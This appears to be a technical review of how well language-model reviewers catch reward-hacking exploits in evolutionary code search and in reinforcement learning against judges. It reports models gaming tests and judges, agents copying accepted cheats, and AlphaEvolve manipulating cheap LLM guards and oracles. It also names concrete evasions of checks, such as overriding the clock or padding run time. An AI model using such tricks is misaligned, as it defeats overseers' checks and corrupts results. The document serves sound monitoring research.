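The six models tested were among the strongest of January 2026. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. Deshpande and colleagues call this score the detection rate and describe 63% as the share of exploits found. It is actually an F1 score, which also depends on false alarms:

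F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flags that are right and R is the share of exploits caught. They calculate the same figure for legitimate transcripts and average the two.

With TRACE's mix of examples, a reviewer that flagged at random would score about 50%. One that rarely flags anything can score lower. If it raised no false alarms, a score of 45% would mean that it caught about one exploit in eight, and 63% about one in three. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms but caught very few of the exploits.

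Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each model to find out why reviewers missed exploits. Some reviewers accepted a shortcut because the user in the transcript had accepted it, or because the agent had been open about it. Others dismissed a degenerate program as poor engineering. An evolved program has no user to accept its shortcuts, but a reviewer could easily dismiss it as poor engineering too.

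Adding more models as reviewers may not catch many more exploits. The three best models gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself on repeated runs 90.1% of the time, so using different models added hardly any more variety in verdicts than rerunning one. Because the reviewers agreed so often and missed many exploits, they probably missed many of the same ones. A panel could therefore be unanimous and still wrong, whereas the problem in *ProgramBench* was split votes.

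Reading programs in groups looks promising for evolutionary search, which always has other programs to compare. But the reviewers on TRACE did better when 90% of a group was legitimate than when 25% was, and a search's top-ranked programs can all use the same exploit, as the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs did in the worst run of a scheduling task that Oved and colleagues examined. A reviewer that read only those 69 would have no legitimate program for comparison, so a group should include some programs from before the score rose.

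### Miss rates for six inexpensive models

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six models on 5,021 items from six of those datasets. Each model gave a probability from 0 to 100 that an item contained an exploit, and 50 or more counted as a flag.

Quan and colleagues' main measure is AUROC, the AUC described earlier. It is the chance that a reviewer scores a random exploit above a random legitimate item. The figures below are pooled, so the two items can come from different datasets. They don't list the overall miss rates, but these can be calculated from the accuracy, the false alarm rate and the number of exploits.

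| Reviewer | Pooled AUROC | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 11% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets) | 0.960 | 7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 14% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 21% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 15% | 35.3% |

All six models are inexpensive and far weaker than the best available in late 2026. Judging the whole set cost less than $5 per model, so a search could afford to run one of them on every candidate. A stronger reviewer might miss fewer exploits.

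The pooled figures somewhat overstate performance because they include easy comparisons, such as a blatant exploit from one dataset against an item from another that clearly contains no exploit. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the within-dataset average is 0.943.

The reviewers caught a much smaller share of exploits on TRACE and on MALT, METR's dataset of agents working on software and research tasks. Both datasets consist of multi-turn transcripts in which the agent uses tools. For the four stronger models with complete results, the share was 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. The published figures imply that Qwen 3.5 Flash missed about 30% of the exploits on TRACE and MALT and 6% on the other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite missed about 34% on TRACE and MALT and 6% on the others, by the same figures.

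Length is only one possible reason, since the tasks, kinds of exploit and source of the labels also differ. People checked the labels for TRACE and MALT, but about three-quarters of the 5,021 items have labels that came from a language model or that nobody verified. The lower results may therefore be more trustworthy.

Many of the other items are also easy or have little to do with code. Nearly half concern style, such as filling a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score depends on positive words. In another dataset, the label depends on whether one check is missing from a test file. Four of the models were 98% to 100% accurate on those items, but a text search for that check would label every one correctly.

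The category closest to tampering with the evaluator covers actions like changing a time limit or patching the program that runs the tests. Of the 43 items in this category, Qwen 3.5 Flash judged 31 correctly and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged 29 correctly. Qwen's score is 72%, but with so few items, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 57% to 83%.

### The effect of instructions and format

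Two of these studies used the same 517 TRACE transcripts and got very different results. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's combined accuracy implies that it judged at least 68% of the TRACE transcripts correctly, even if it made no mistakes on MALT. GPT-5.2's score of 45% means its accuracy was at most about 57%. A reviewer's miss rate depends on its prompt and how readily it flags transcripts, as well as on the model. The prompt or the flagging threshold probably explains the difference here, because GPT-5.2 is much more capable than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

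Removing the agent's reasoning from a transcript can also change how well a reviewer performs. Quan and colleagues removed only the reasoning from 800 transcripts. Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, while GPT-5 Nano's stayed at 0.816. On a larger set, removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 0.779 to 0.849. A search like FunSearch stores no reasoning, so the results without reasoning are more relevant to checking its programs.

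Quan and colleagues also tried having a model pick out the suspicious passages before the reviewer gave its verdict. The AUROC was 0.958 when Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs, but 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano picked the passages and Qwen reviewed them. Using a cheap model to shorten long programs for an expensive reviewer could therefore lead to more missed exploits.

### Newer models and longer records

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on HackBench, a benchmark of 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research. Each record contains at least one exploit, and the reviewer has to identify the commands that make up the exploit. The median record has 264 commands, and the median number that belong to an exploit is one.

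Claude Opus 5 did best. On average it found 73% of the exploit commands in a record, and 70% of the commands it named were actual exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of the commands it named were actual exploits. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found 55% and 58%, so newer models seem to miss fewer exploits. Developers have released stronger models since these tests.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the miss rates above, because a reviewer might correctly decide that a record contains an exploit but name the wrong command. HackBench also can't measure how often reviewers would flag records without exploits, because every record in it contains one.

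In 128 of the records, a language model had inserted the exploit into an agent's real work. Two other models audited the result, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed. The remaining 41 exploits occurred naturally. GPT-5.6 Sol searched real records for them and people checked what it found, so the benchmark omits any that it overlooked. *EvilGenie* has the same limitation. In this benchmark, it may raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

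### What these rates would mean for 1,000 candidates

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates and 8% of them contain an exploit. A reviewer with Qwen 3.5 Flash's overall rates of 90% detection and 3.5% false alarms would catch 72 of the 80 exploits and miss 8. It would also flag about 32 of the 920 programs without exploits, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong.

The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. The second row below uses Qwen's approximate rates on TRACE and MALT, and the third assumes that exploits are rare.

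| Exploits | Detection | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | Honest programs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 3.5% | 72 | 8 | 32 | 69% |
| 80 | 70% | 9.5% | 56 | 24 | 87 | 39% |
| 10 | 90% | 3.5% | 9 | 1 | 35 | 21% |

The 8% figure is close to the 7.8% of candidates that Vesper's reviewer flagged in one condition, but flags include false alarms. A reviewer with the rates in the first row would flag 7.8% of candidates if only about 5% contained exploits. Vesper's reviewer may have flagged programs less readily than such a reviewer would. With a false alarm rate of 3.5%, it would have flagged about 13 of the smaller model's 376 programs, but it flagged none.

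Eight missed exploits are less than 1% of the 896 candidates that would pass review. But a search favours high scores, and if all eight had inflated scores, they could take the top eight places. They could fill almost a third of a 25-program database like Vesper's.

The calculation also treats every verdict as independent. Programs in a search share ancestors, so the 80 exploits could be 80 copies of one trick. A reviewer that misses the trick in one program will probably miss it in most of the others, so the number of misses in a single run could be close to 0 or close to 80.

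### Why evolved programs may be harder to judge

No published study appears to have measured how many exploits a reviewer misses among evolved programs. Researchers have found exploits in evolved code by rerunning programs and by reading them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* found them by adding a probe that showed which tokens a program kept. The researchers did not test whether a reviewer would have found the same exploits.

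Some of these exploits look much less like cheating than the usual benchmark examples. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for rules that decide which items to keep in a computer's cache. Each rule had to report how many bytes of extra data it stored per item. Manual inspection found that all fifty rules reported too little, while the evaluator credited them with improvements of 3% to 5.1% over a simple baseline. The language model may have made a mistake, and to notice it a reviewer would have to add up the sizes of the variables and compare the total with the declared number.

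Oved and colleagues found an exploit in Cloudcast, a task about planning cheap data transfers. The evaluator calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program submitted, without checking them against the real network. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and be charged a fraction of the true cost. Running the program again reproduced the false score, and only comparing the submitted network with the real one exposed it. A reviewer would need to see the evaluator's code to know that altered network data affected the cost.

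Selection could also make the surviving exploits unusual. Benchmarks take their exploits from ordinary attempts or from a model told to cheat. A search tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scorers, and if a reviewer removes the obvious exploits, the rest are those it finds hard to recognise. The search also gets many attempts against the same reviewer. However, extreme scores can come from crude tricks. On the scheduling task, one program scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions, and a reviewer might well notice that.

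Reviewers probably miss more exploits in long, tangled code, and evolved programs like Amazon's kernels are far longer than a contest solution. But a reviewer of evolved code usually reads one finished program, which may be easier to follow than hundreds of commands. The results on TRACE and MALT are therefore only a rough guide to how often reviewers miss exploits in evolved programs.

A reviewer trained on known exploits may still miss other kinds. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of six datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When the training data included examples from all six datasets, the AUROC on other examples from them was 0.997. A reviewer trained on kernel exploits could similarly do very well on kernels and badly on cache rules.

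Oved and colleagues could test directly how often a reviewer misses exploits, using their logs of 600 evolutionary runs. They can tell whether a scheduling program places every transaction by running it again, so they could give the programs to a reviewer and count how many exploits it approves. They have rerun only the programs that were about to take the lead, about six per run, so a full test would require many more reruns. It would also cover only a few kinds of exploit.

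## Whether the search can evolve programs that fool the reviewer

A search can fill up with exploits that its reviewer accepts, even if no part of the search is designed to deceive it. A reviewer that reads many programs may miss an exploit by chance, and the program containing it may then become a parent and pass the exploit on to its descendants. If the language model that writes the programs receives the reviewer's verdicts or reasons, it may also adapt to what the reviewer overlooks.

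Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures these effects in an evolutionary search with a reviewer. The evidence comes from related settings: language models trained against automated judges, groups of coding agents, and two unusual AlphaEvolve experiments.

### Many chances to slip through

Suppose a search produces h exploits and the reviewer misses each one with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

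1 − (1 − m)ʰ.

When Vesper's agents could consult past trials, its reviewer flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If a run produces 92 exploits (h = 92), a reviewer that misses 1% of exploits has about a 60% chance of passing at least one, and a reviewer that misses 5% has about a 99% chance. To keep the risk below 5%, the reviewer could miss only about one exploit in 1,800. The figure of 92 is only a rough estimate of the number of exploits, because it counts flagged programs.

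In practice, the reviewer's errors are likely to be correlated. If the 92 exploits used only five tricks, and the reviewer gave the same verdict on every version of a trick, the search would have only five separate chances to fool the reviewer.

| Miss rate | 92 independent exploits | 92 exploits using five tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 5% |
| 5% | 99% | 23% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 41% |

Correlated errors make a run with no misses more likely, but they make a bad run worse. At a 5% miss rate, the average number of misses is 4.6 in both columns. With independent errors, a few exploits get through in almost every run. When the exploits share five tricks, most runs have no misses, but if the reviewer misses one trick, about 18 programs that use it get through.

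The effect of resubmitting a program also depends on the kind of error the reviewer makes. If the errors are random, a flagged program may pass when it is resubmitted with a trivial change. If they are systematic, resubmitting achieves nothing, but a trick that passes once will keep passing. Language models' consistency on repeated runs over the TRACE transcripts suggests that their errors are mostly systematic. If so, a longer search is dangerous mainly because it produces a greater variety of tricks.

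### What one missed exploit can do

A missed exploit does the most harm when it is in an island's top-scoring program. In Vesper, when an island holds its full five programs, the top-scoring one is the parent of about 70% of the island's new candidates, so one missed exploit there can shape most of the programs that follow.

An exploit that passes review could also spread to the other islands. Ishibashi and colleagues arrange the islands in a ring and copy the top 10% of each to its neighbours after every 50 programs. If 10% of an island's five programs rounds up to one and both neighbours receive it, an exploit that stays on top would reach three islands at the next migration and all five at the following one. Reviewing new candidates doesn't prevent this, because migration copies a program that has already passed.

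Vesper reviews every child, so the outcome depends on whether the reviewer repeats its mistake. A run of 568 candidates gives each island about 114. Suppose an exploit passes review halfway through the run and remains its island's top-scoring program. It would be the parent of about 40 of the island's 57 remaining candidates. If all 40 keep the exploit and the reviewer misses a random 5% of them, about two pass and the other 38 are wasted, which is two-thirds of the island's remaining work. If the reviewer always misses this exploit, all 40 pass.

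This is a worst case, since an agent may find the trick in its parent and remove it. But the search could guard against it with little extra compute by reviewing a parent again when the reviewer flags several of its children.

The search can lose good programs in the meantime. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a run without a reviewer in which an exploit took the top score at iteration 1,264. The researchers reported the best legitimate program, from iteration 1,073, as the run's result, but the search had not retained it. Deleting an exploit from the population won't recover such a program unless the search also keeps an archive.

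### When an exploit spreads and when it dies out

The closest study of inheritance is *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained two models that learned to trick the software running their tests. They then showed an ordinary model several passing programs that one of these models had written for other problems, and it wrote its own solution to a new problem. The next model saw the ordinary model's passing programs, and so on for six steps, so only the first ordinary model in each chain saw the trained model's programs.

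Hu and colleagues derive a condition for exploits to become more common along the chain. While exploits are rare, their share of the passing programs changes at each step by a factor of

R = kθ₁ / u₀.

Here k is the number of examples shown, θ₁ is the chance that a model writes an exploit when exactly one of those examples is an exploit, and u₀ is the chance that a model shown no exploits writes a passing program. Exploits spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Harder problems can raise R because fewer honest programs pass, leaving fewer to dilute the exploits.

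For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was about 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the exploits came with comments justifying them, and below 1 without the comments. The justifications became more common and more persuasive as the code moved along these chains.

A reviewer between the steps changes the factor to

R × (share of exploits accepted) / (share of other passing programs accepted).

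To bring the factor of 3.40 below 1, the reviewer has to accept exploits less than 29% as often as other passing programs. With Qwen 3.5 Flash's overall rates from the previous section, 10% misses and 3.5% false alarms, the factor would fall to about 0.35. With its rates on long agent transcripts, roughly 30% and 9.5%, the factor would be about 1.13, and exploits would still spread. These estimates combine results from different tasks, but they show that a reviewer can catch most exploits and still not stop them from spreading.

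Programs probably inherit exploits more easily in an evolutionary search than in these chains. The parent solves the same problem as the child, so its exploit already works and the model only has to leave it in place. The search also favours programs with higher scores, whereas the chains treated all passing programs alike. R describes only the early stage, when exploits are rare, so an R below 1 doesn't guarantee that they will die out once they are common.

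Hu and colleagues found one way to stop the spread, which was to mix correct solutions into the pool from which each model's examples were drawn. Exploits persisted when correct solutions made up 36% of the pool but declined at 53% and 69%. An evolutionary search could similarly include a few carefully checked programs in every prompt, though this might reduce the variety of new ideas.

### Exploits that spread after a flag

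Barring a program from parent selection doesn't stop a model from copying its trick if the model can still read the program. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code.

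When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, a language model reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Those 59 agents, or 34%, may not all have been copying. In another experiment, 33% cheated before the record contained anything, apparently because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Vaid found stronger evidence of copying by showing agents the same cheat and changing only its label. Most agents copied it even when the label said "rejected". Adding a line that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

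In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code. If a model learned a trick from reading flagged programs, comparing its new programs with them line by line could therefore miss the trick.

Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, which gave them a much stronger reason to cheat than an evolutionary search normally does, because honest programs in a search can still improve their scores. On the other hand, opening the record was optional, while an evolutionary search shows the model the parent's code and asks it to build on that code.

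The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote exploits 74% of the time after seeing five examples from one source, while GPT-5.5 did so 0.2% of the time. Neither result justifies assuming that one company's models are safe to use without checking the flagged code they can read.

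Vaid lists removing rejected cheats from the record as a question for future research. Vesper may already do something similar. Its overview says that only programs that pass review enter the database that agents consult, but its section on the reviewer says only that rejected programs are excluded from parent selection. If the overview is right, agents could learn from the database only those tricks that the reviewer missed.

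### How AlphaEvolve exploited cheap language models

The most direct evidence that program evolution can fool a language model comes from AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues include "unreliable LLM queries to cheap models" in their list of loopholes, and they explain the phrase when describing two experiments in which the evolved programs could query language models.

The first was a guessing game. A program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, or 10 to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that had been given the answer. Scoring each program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so Georgiev and colleagues used a very cheap model. They told it never to reveal the function, but AlphaEvolve found ways of asking that sometimes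 made it do so. The best programs then competed on how quickly they could get the answer out of it.

Limiting the oracle to "yes" or "no" solved that problem but left another, because the cheap model often gave wrong answers to harder questions.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards, who followed different rules about lying. AlphaEvolve soon found a line of questioning that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began manipulating the guards, and the average rose to $96, $98, $103 and finally $110.

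How much of this was cheating is debatable. The original strategy was correct, and the early changes only made up for the guards' mistakes. The final program was clearly an exploit, because it made the guards abandon their rules and would not have worked on guards that followed them.

These models were part of the evaluator, and the evolved programs queried them directly while running. A reviewer only reads a program's code, so a search has less opportunity to experiment on the reviewer. The guards were also much weaker than the models available now. But a search that reviews every candidate has to make many model calls, so there is the same reason to use a cheap model as the reviewer. Vesper used the cheaper of its two models for this job.

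The guard experiment also shows why a graded response is risky. Each better manipulation earned a few more dollars, so AlphaEvolve could keep it and build on it. Adding a reviewer's score from 0 to 10 to a program's fitness would similarly reward gradual progress towards fooling the reviewer. A pass or fail result gives the search less information, although it still reveals which programs survived.

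*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, also notes that language models can manipulate labelling systems to appear more successful.

### Models trained against a judge

Much more evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the reviewer's verdicts change the model that writes the programs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems in a setting where it could overwrite the tests. A larger model, Qwen3 235B, reviewed the answers, and a flag reduced the small model's reward. In most runs, the small model still ended up exploiting the tests, in ways the reviewer increasingly missed.

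Reviewers' accuracy before training was a poor guide to their accuracy during it. Four reviewers were about equally accurate on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly with GLM 5.1 as the reviewer, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

The researchers also simulated reviewers by reversing some of the correct verdicts at random. A simulated reviewer with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real reviewers of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. At 90% accuracy, an exploit earned an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

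This reassuring result about random errors may not hold for evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning responds to average reward, which is low for an exploit that the reviewer catches nine times in ten. An evolutionary search keeps its best programs, so one exploit that gets past the reviewer can matter more than nine that are caught. If the reviewer's errors are random, it would still catch most of that exploit's descendants.

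*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a grade with judges that grade immediately. The judges graded the quality of written answers instead of looking for exploits. The standard was a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which supplied the grades used to train the judges and later graded the models that had trained against those judges.

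Models trained against judges that didn't reason got nearly perfect grades from those judges but eventually got low grades from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this. Models trained against reasoning judges got high grades from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found the best-performing model had learned to deceive judges instead of answering well.

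The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. When GPT-4.1 judged a public creative-writing benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to target the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to recognise it. Adding each newly discovered exploit to a reviewer's instructions may therefore not be enough.

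The effect doesn't always appear. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of tasks. In one run, the share of answers to held-out factual questions that GPT-4o judged correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% after some 400 training steps. The other 15 looked normal.

The model had found a style of presentation that GPT-4o favoured, without learning the facts. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer. Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the answers judged correct, but the table shows that it is a share of all answers. About 15% of the answers judged correct contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the end-of-training figure is so much lower than 95%.

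When GPT-4o judged the same answers five times, 95% to 97% of them got the same grade every time, so taking a majority vote would have changed very little. Su later switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and has not seen the problem again in many more runs. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the new judge. If one run in 16 would have had the problem even without the switch, it would take about 46 clean runs before luck became an unlikely explanation.

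### How far the training results apply

An ordinary evolutionary search would face less of a problem than the results from training suggest, for two reasons. In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Su, the judge's grade was all or most of the reward, and no program had to run. In a search, fooling the reviewer doesn't help a program unless it also gets a high score from the evaluator. Most searches also use a fixed model, which can't learn to evade the reviewer through changes to its weights.

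A fixed model can still pick up tricks from its prompt. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation. An evolutionary search usually starts a new conversation for each program, but it carries the code forward.

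Some systems, such as CUDA-L1, combine training with evolutionary search. *Frontis-MA1* trained a model with a penalty for flagged code and then used it in an evolutionary search. If the model had learned to write exploits that avoid flags, it would have continued to do so during the search. The results on training against a judge are therefore much more relevant to these systems than to those that only use search.

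Evasion is also avoidable in some settings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a second task, in which a model wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. The original reviewer did not reduce the inventions, but a more capable reviewer that flagged more readily, combined with easier problems, eliminated them. An evolutionary search could also use a stricter threshold, though this would cause more false alarms.

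### Keeping verdicts from the writing model

The simplest precaution is to hide the reviewer's verdicts and reasons from the model that writes the programs. The reviewer removes any program it flags, and later prompts contain no trace of it. The model therefore can't read the reviewer's objections and work around them.

Even if the model that writes the programs never learns that a reviewer exists, it still sees the programs that passed review. If these include an exploit, the model sees an example of what the reviewer accepts, and selection can build up more such examples.

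No published work seems to have compared hidden and visible reviewer verdicts in evolutionary search, and related results are mixed. Hu and colleagues sent rejections back to a pair of models that had up to 16 attempts at each problem. Every reviewer they tested reduced the share of exploits in the final submissions, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. Showing the verdicts did not cause widespread evasion in that experiment. But 16 attempts is a short search, and the experiment did not test a reviewer whose verdicts were hidden.

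The training study compared penalising flagged answers with dropping them. Dropping an answer resembles barring a program from parent selection, and it brought no benefit when the reviewer was a language model. The model being trained still learned from every exploit that passed review, so hiding verdicts may do little unless the reviewer misses few exploits.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A model that isn't given the reason its programs were removed may keep writing the same exploit, and it can't correct a legitimate program that was flagged by mistake. The kernel-writing system from Tehrani and colleagues could instead give its model the reason for a flag.

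A compromise is to tell the model about the flaw in the evaluator and the rule against using it, without mentioning the reviewer. Vaid's experiments offer some support for this. When the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, a teammate's warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In a search, this would mean fixing the evaluator or changing the prompt as soon as someone confirms an exploit, and removing the programs descended from it at the same time.

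### A second reviewer outside selection

Another precaution is to have a different model read some of the programs that passed, without using its verdicts in the search. The search then does not directly select for programs that fool this second reviewer. If the second reviewer flags a growing share of accepted programs as the run goes on, the search has probably found a weakness in the first.

A second reviewer provides an independent check only if its verdicts don't affect selection. A team that restarts the search whenever the second reviewer rejects the result, and stops when it accepts one, is selecting for programs that satisfy both reviewers.

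Results from training suggest that the second reviewer may share many of the first reviewer's weaknesses. After Qwen3-4B trained against Qwen3 235B, the larger model's accuracy was 43% lower, and the accuracy of three reviewers not used in the training was 30% to 34% lower. The confidence intervals are wide because the comparison used only three runs, but all three of those reviewers' losses were large. GPT-4.1's failure to detect the deceptive answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment also suggests shared weaknesses. The second reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a program is legitimate, though its flags are still useful.

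These models had learned to evade a judge through training. An exploit that passed by chance in an evolutionary search might be easier for another model to catch, but nobody has measured this either.

What the second reviewer sees may also affect its independence. Hu and colleagues found that most of their reviewers accepted more exploits when shown that the code had passed its tests. A second reviewer should probably judge the code before it sees the score or the first verdict. It could then check whether the code explains the score.

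### An experiment that would test this

A direct test needs a task whose evaluator has a known weakness, and a reliable check for exploits that is hidden from the search. The database-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues examined would be suitable, because rerunning a program shows whether it has left out any transactions.

The experiment would run the same search under five conditions.

| Reviewer | Flagged programs | What the writing model sees |
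|---|---|---|
| none | – | code and scores |
| language model | removed | code and scores |
| language model | removed | code, scores and verdicts |
| language model | removed | code, scores, verdicts and reasons |
| simulated, with random errors | removed | code and scores |

The researchers would measure the language model's miss and false alarm rates on programs from the runs without a reviewer. A simulated reviewer would then take the true answer from the hidden check and make random errors at the same rates. Because random errors give the search no consistent weakness to find, runs with this reviewer would show how many exploits get through by chance and inheritance alone.

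The main result would be how the share of exploits that the reviewer misses changes from early to late in each run. If the share rises with the real reviewer but not with the simulated one, selection is favoring exploits that the real reviewer tends to miss. If it rises further when the model can read the reviewer's verdicts or reasons, the model is adapting to them. Records of each program's ancestors would show whether the missed exploits descend from one program or arose separately. A second reviewer could read the saved programs afterwards, which would also test whether the exploits that fooled the first reviewer fool another.

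With 40 runs per condition, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 50% in the share of runs whose winning program is an exploit. In Ishibashi and colleagues' tests, a run of OpenEvolve with gpt-5.2 cost $107. At that price, all 200 runs would cost about $21,000, not including review.

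## How review compares with tests and static checks

An evolutionary search can do much of its checking without a second language model. A static check takes milliseconds and gives the same result every time, and a held-out test measures what a program does rather than how its code looks. A language model reviewer is less reliable, but it can detect an exploit that nobody anticipated.

| Kind of exploit | What a mechanical check catches | What may take a reader to catch | What both can miss |
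|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit only the test inputs | Wrong output on new inputs, implausibly short run times | A wrong formula that happens to agree with the reference on every test | Overfitting in code that contains no visible trick |
| False timing | Work on other streams, times below the hardware's limit | A new way of postponing work until the clock stops | Modest gains that depend on how the evaluator reuses memory |
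| Tampering | Edits to protected code, banned functions | Permitted code that replaces a function while the program runs | Changes to files that nobody compares or shows the reviewer |
| Metric shortcuts | Broken constraints that the evaluator tests directly | Skipped work that no constraint forbids | Errors in a simulator that the reviewer also takes as correct |

Automated checks can catch many exploits that only review caught at first, once someone has seen them. CUDA-L1's placeholder object passed the evaluator until people read the code, but a one-line check of the output's type can now reject it.

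### Google's checks for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends five general checks:

- Reject programs that use any of seven Python names, including os, eval and getattr.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable block hasn't changed.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Suspect a hard-coded answer if the program finishes in microseconds.
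- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the writing model can't see.

It also advises users to test the winners on held-out data after the search.

These checks are easy to run and worth having, but each leaves gaps. Comparing protected code would have stopped the cache program that rewrote an off-limits function, but it wouldn't stop code inside the editable block from changing something elsewhere at run time. If the evaluator runs in the same process, a Python program can import the time module and replace its clock with a function that always returns zero, using an ordinary assignment and none of the seven banned names. The list of banned names also omits open, which reads and writes files, so it is best treated as a starting point. A list of permitted imports would be stricter.

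Running a program twice exposes one that relies on lucky random numbers, but it misses hard-coded answers and outputs stored during the first run, because these are the same both times. Changing the input for the second run would catch more. A program can easily defeat the time check by running longer with a pointless loop, and on circle packing the check would flag stored coordinates even though they are a fair answer to that problem.

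Hiding the scoring code makes it harder for the model that writes the programs to target a flaw in it, although the search may still find one by trial and error. The reviewer, however, should have access to the code.

Penalties need care too. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests a score such as −10,000 for a program that fails validation. That number has to replace the program's score. If the evaluator only subtracted 10,000, the exploits in Vesper's unreviewed runs, which scored above 10¹⁰, would still have come first. For broken constraints, the guide prefers a penalty that shrinks as a program gets closer to being valid, because this gives the search something to improve. The objective is then

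score − w × penalty,

and AlphaEvolve may find it worthwhile to pay. If breaking a constraint adds 30 to the score and carries a penalty of 5, the exploit wins whenever w is below 6.

Neither page proposes that a language model review the programs, and the evaluator guide advises against letting one calculate scores. That advice is sound for scoring, as AlphaEvolve showed when it gradually manipulated the puzzle guards. But it isn't a reason to avoid a reviewer that only passes or rejects programs, and AlphaEvolve's option for language model grading would allow one.

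### Text rules for kernels

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, relied on text rules when they used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels. An incorrect kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned

0.3 + (PyTorch's time / the kernel's time).

A program that copied the PyTorch reference, and so matched its speed, scored 1.3. Smaller models in early experiments often did this. Some programs called PyTorch directly. Others wrapped a broken kernel in `try` and `except` so that PyTorch took over when the kernel failed. A third group defined a class that inherited everything from the reference and contained only `pass`.

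Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to any program containing torch.nn (PyTorch's library of neural network components), "try", "except" or "pass". These terms have many harmless uses, but a model can usually write a kernel without them, so false alarms do little harm. The rule against torch.nn must have exceptions, because the paper's showcase kernel uses that library to store its weights.

The rules are also easy to get around. A program can call PyTorch's matrix multiplication, which lies outside torch.nn, or put a comment string where "pass" would go. The paper does not report how many exploits the rules caught or missed.

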